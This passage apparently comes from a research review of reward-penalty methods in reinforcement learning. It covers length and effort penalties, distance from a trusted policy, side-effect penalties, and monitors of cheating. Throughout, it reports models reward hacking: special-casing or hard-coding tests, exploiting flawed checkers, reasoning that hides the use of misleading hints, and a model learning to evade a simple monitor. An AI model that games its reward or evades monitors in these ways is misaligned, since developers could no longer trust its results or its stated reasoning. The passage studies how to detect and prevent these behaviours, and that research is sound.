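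*Beyond Token Length* (2025) compared a penalty on tokens with one on paragraphs. Accuracy on one set of math problems was 64.2 percent with the token penalty and 92.0 percent with the paragraph penalty. But the token penalty also led to answers less than half as long, so it may have been too strong. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether each use of a tool, such as a web search, was necessary, and reduces the reward only for unnecessary uses. The penalty therefore no longer measures effort alone, because it also depends on the second model's judgment of what the task requires.

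### Length penalties and shortcuts

A coding model can pass a test by solving the problem or by recognizing the test's input and printing the expected output. Roth and colleagues note that Anthropic observed the second, known as special-casing, in its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A length penalty could encourage special-casing even if it applies only to successful runs. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a coding agent with such a penalty. A successful run earns 1 point if it uses at most N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) points if it uses n > N tokens. If N is 5,000 and α is 0.1, an honest solution that takes 20,000 tokens earns 0.86 points, while a special-cased one that takes 3,000 earns the full point, as long as both pass the tests.

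Hidden tests can keep a length penalty from rewarding short programs that cheat. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 outputs from its coding model and found signs of cheating in 60, mostly memorized answers to the sample tests. Of those 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, so they would earn nothing for being short if the reward depended on hidden tests.

No published study seems to have trained a coding model with and without a length penalty and compared how often it special-cased tests. The closest evidence comes from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who applied three kinds of length pressure to three models. The models became no more sycophantic (inclined to change an answer to suit the user's views), but they often became less consistent. In the most striking case, a model that judged from medical records whether patients had diabetes gave its most common answer 99.4 percent of the time before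 the training and 83.5 percent afterwards.

Shorter reasoning can also make a shortcut harder to notice. Lewis-Lim et al. added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. When one of the models gave the hinted answer, a second model read only its reasoning and judged whether it had ignored the hint. The second model judged that the hint had been ignored in 6 percent of these cases before the training and in 40 percent under the tightest length limit.

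Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest how a length penalty might affect cheating. In one coding task, a deliberately flawed checker accepted any program that contained the word "else", and the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning. In a math task, the checker accepted any negative number, and two larger models still wrote out their reasoning but then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A length penalty would reward them for dropping the reasoning and keeping the minus sign. Training models on these tasks with several penalty weights would be a fairly simple way to test whether they do so.

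### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from behavior the designer already trusts. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward used in training. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behavior they are used to seeing.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The goal was to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when training maximized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Penalizing the self-driving cars for energy use would hardly have discouraged this,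 since a stopped car uses very little.

Their remedy is to penalize the new policy for getting into situations that are rare under a trusted base policy. Training maximizes

J_proxy − λ √χ²

where J_proxy is the average proxy reward and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. To calculate χ², divide how often each combination occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy, average this ratio over the new policy's behavior, and subtract 1. Suppose that the base policy spends 1 percent of its time stopped on a ramp. If the new policy spends 2 percent of its time there, χ² is about 0.01. If it spends half its time there, χ² is about 24.

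The weight comes from a formula:

λ = s √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and s is the standard deviation of the proxy. The weight can therefore be smaller when the proxy tracks the goal closely. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, with this weight, any policy that scores higher than the base policy on the combined objective also earns more true reward. The proof requires that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. An effort penalty has no comparable guarantee, but this one depends on knowing r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

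The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where values closer to zero are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, staying close to base policy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

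These are medians over five seeds. The third row uses whichever of several weights scored best on the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. In the pandemic simulation, staying close to the base policy achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement over it.

The glucose simulation also shows that a cost penalty can cause harm. The policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy gave too much weight to saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less at each step was enough to push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences from the base policy's individual actions did not prevent this, and it left patients slightly worse off than under the base policy. The penalty had to cover the situations that those actions led to.

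Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the difference between policies by training a classifier to tell their behavior apart. Peng and colleagues likewise trained a classifier to tell recorded movement from simulated movement. A motion prior can be seen as a way to keep a policy close to a reference, with recordings as the reference instead of a base policy.

Keeping a model close to its original behavior works less well when cheating looks almost normal. A cheat that only adds a minus sign, for example, changes very little of the text. Developers of language models commonly penalize differences between the probabilities that the new model and the original assign to each token, but Wang and colleagues found that a measure of this kind rose about equally in cheating and honest models.

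### Penalizing side effects and cheating directly

Another approach is to penalize lasting changes to the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) bases the penalty on which situations the agent can still bring about. The reachability of a situation is the highest expected value of γᴺ the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot moves a vase that it could put back in ten steps. The reachability of the original scene falls from 1 to about 0.90. If the robot breaks the vase, reachability falls to zero. The penalty compares these values with what they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

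Side-effect penalties and effort penalties discourage different faults. Waving the arms uses energy but changes nothing permanently, so only an effort penalty discourages it. Knocking over a vase takes almost no energy, so preventing it requires a side-effect penalty. Neither penalty does much to stop an agent from cheating by reading an answer file, and an agent that does nothing scores well under both.

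Designers can also penalize particular actions. In *RLVP* (2026), an agent penalized for destructive commands issued them one-sixth as often as one trained on the outcome alone, and it issued more productive commands overall. *RLVP* recommends penalizing a concrete action that a program can check, rather than a lack of progress. It also recommends rewarding an acceptable alternative that the agent can find early in training, but a walker that has not learned to take a step has no such alternative to standing still.

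The most direct option is to penalize cheating itself. *hacktrace* (2026) used a monitor that estimates from a coding model's internal activity whether the model is cheating. One model cheated in 95.9 percent of its passing solutions under ordinary training and in 4.0 percent with a strong penalty based on the monitor. Weak penalties did not suppress cheating, and the model learned to evade a simpler monitor based on word frequencies.

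These methods differ mainly in what they add to the reward about the designer's intent.

| Penalty on | What the designer adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A preference for using less | Cheating may take less effort than the task |
| Distance from a trusted policy | Examples of acceptable behavior | Good but unfamiliar strategies lose reward, and some cheats look normal |
| Side effects | A preference for keeping changes reversible | Waste and some kinds of cheating leave no lasting trace |
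| Detected cheating | Examples of cheating | The agent may find a cheat that the monitor misses |

### The case for penalizing effort

An effort penalty adds the least information about intent, which also makes it easy to use. It needs no demonstrations, trusted policy or labeled examples of cheating. A robot with a new kind of body may have no trusted policy. Its training starts from a policy that falls over, and staying close to that would be useless. An energy cost can be reused from another robot, as Kordos and colleagues showed.

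An effort penalty can also remove many defects at once, including ones the designer has not noticed. Arora and Zanette, for example, did not have to list the ways a model can waste words. Energy and computing time are also worth saving for their own sake, so the penalty can be useful even when it has no effect on cheating.

An effort penalty is safest when something else already rules out low-effort ways to cheat. For a walking robot, the risk of falling rules out some of them. A coding agent needs hidden tests or a monitor. If those work, a length penalty applied only to passing programs can favor the shorter of two real solutions without rewarding a program that hard-codes the answers.
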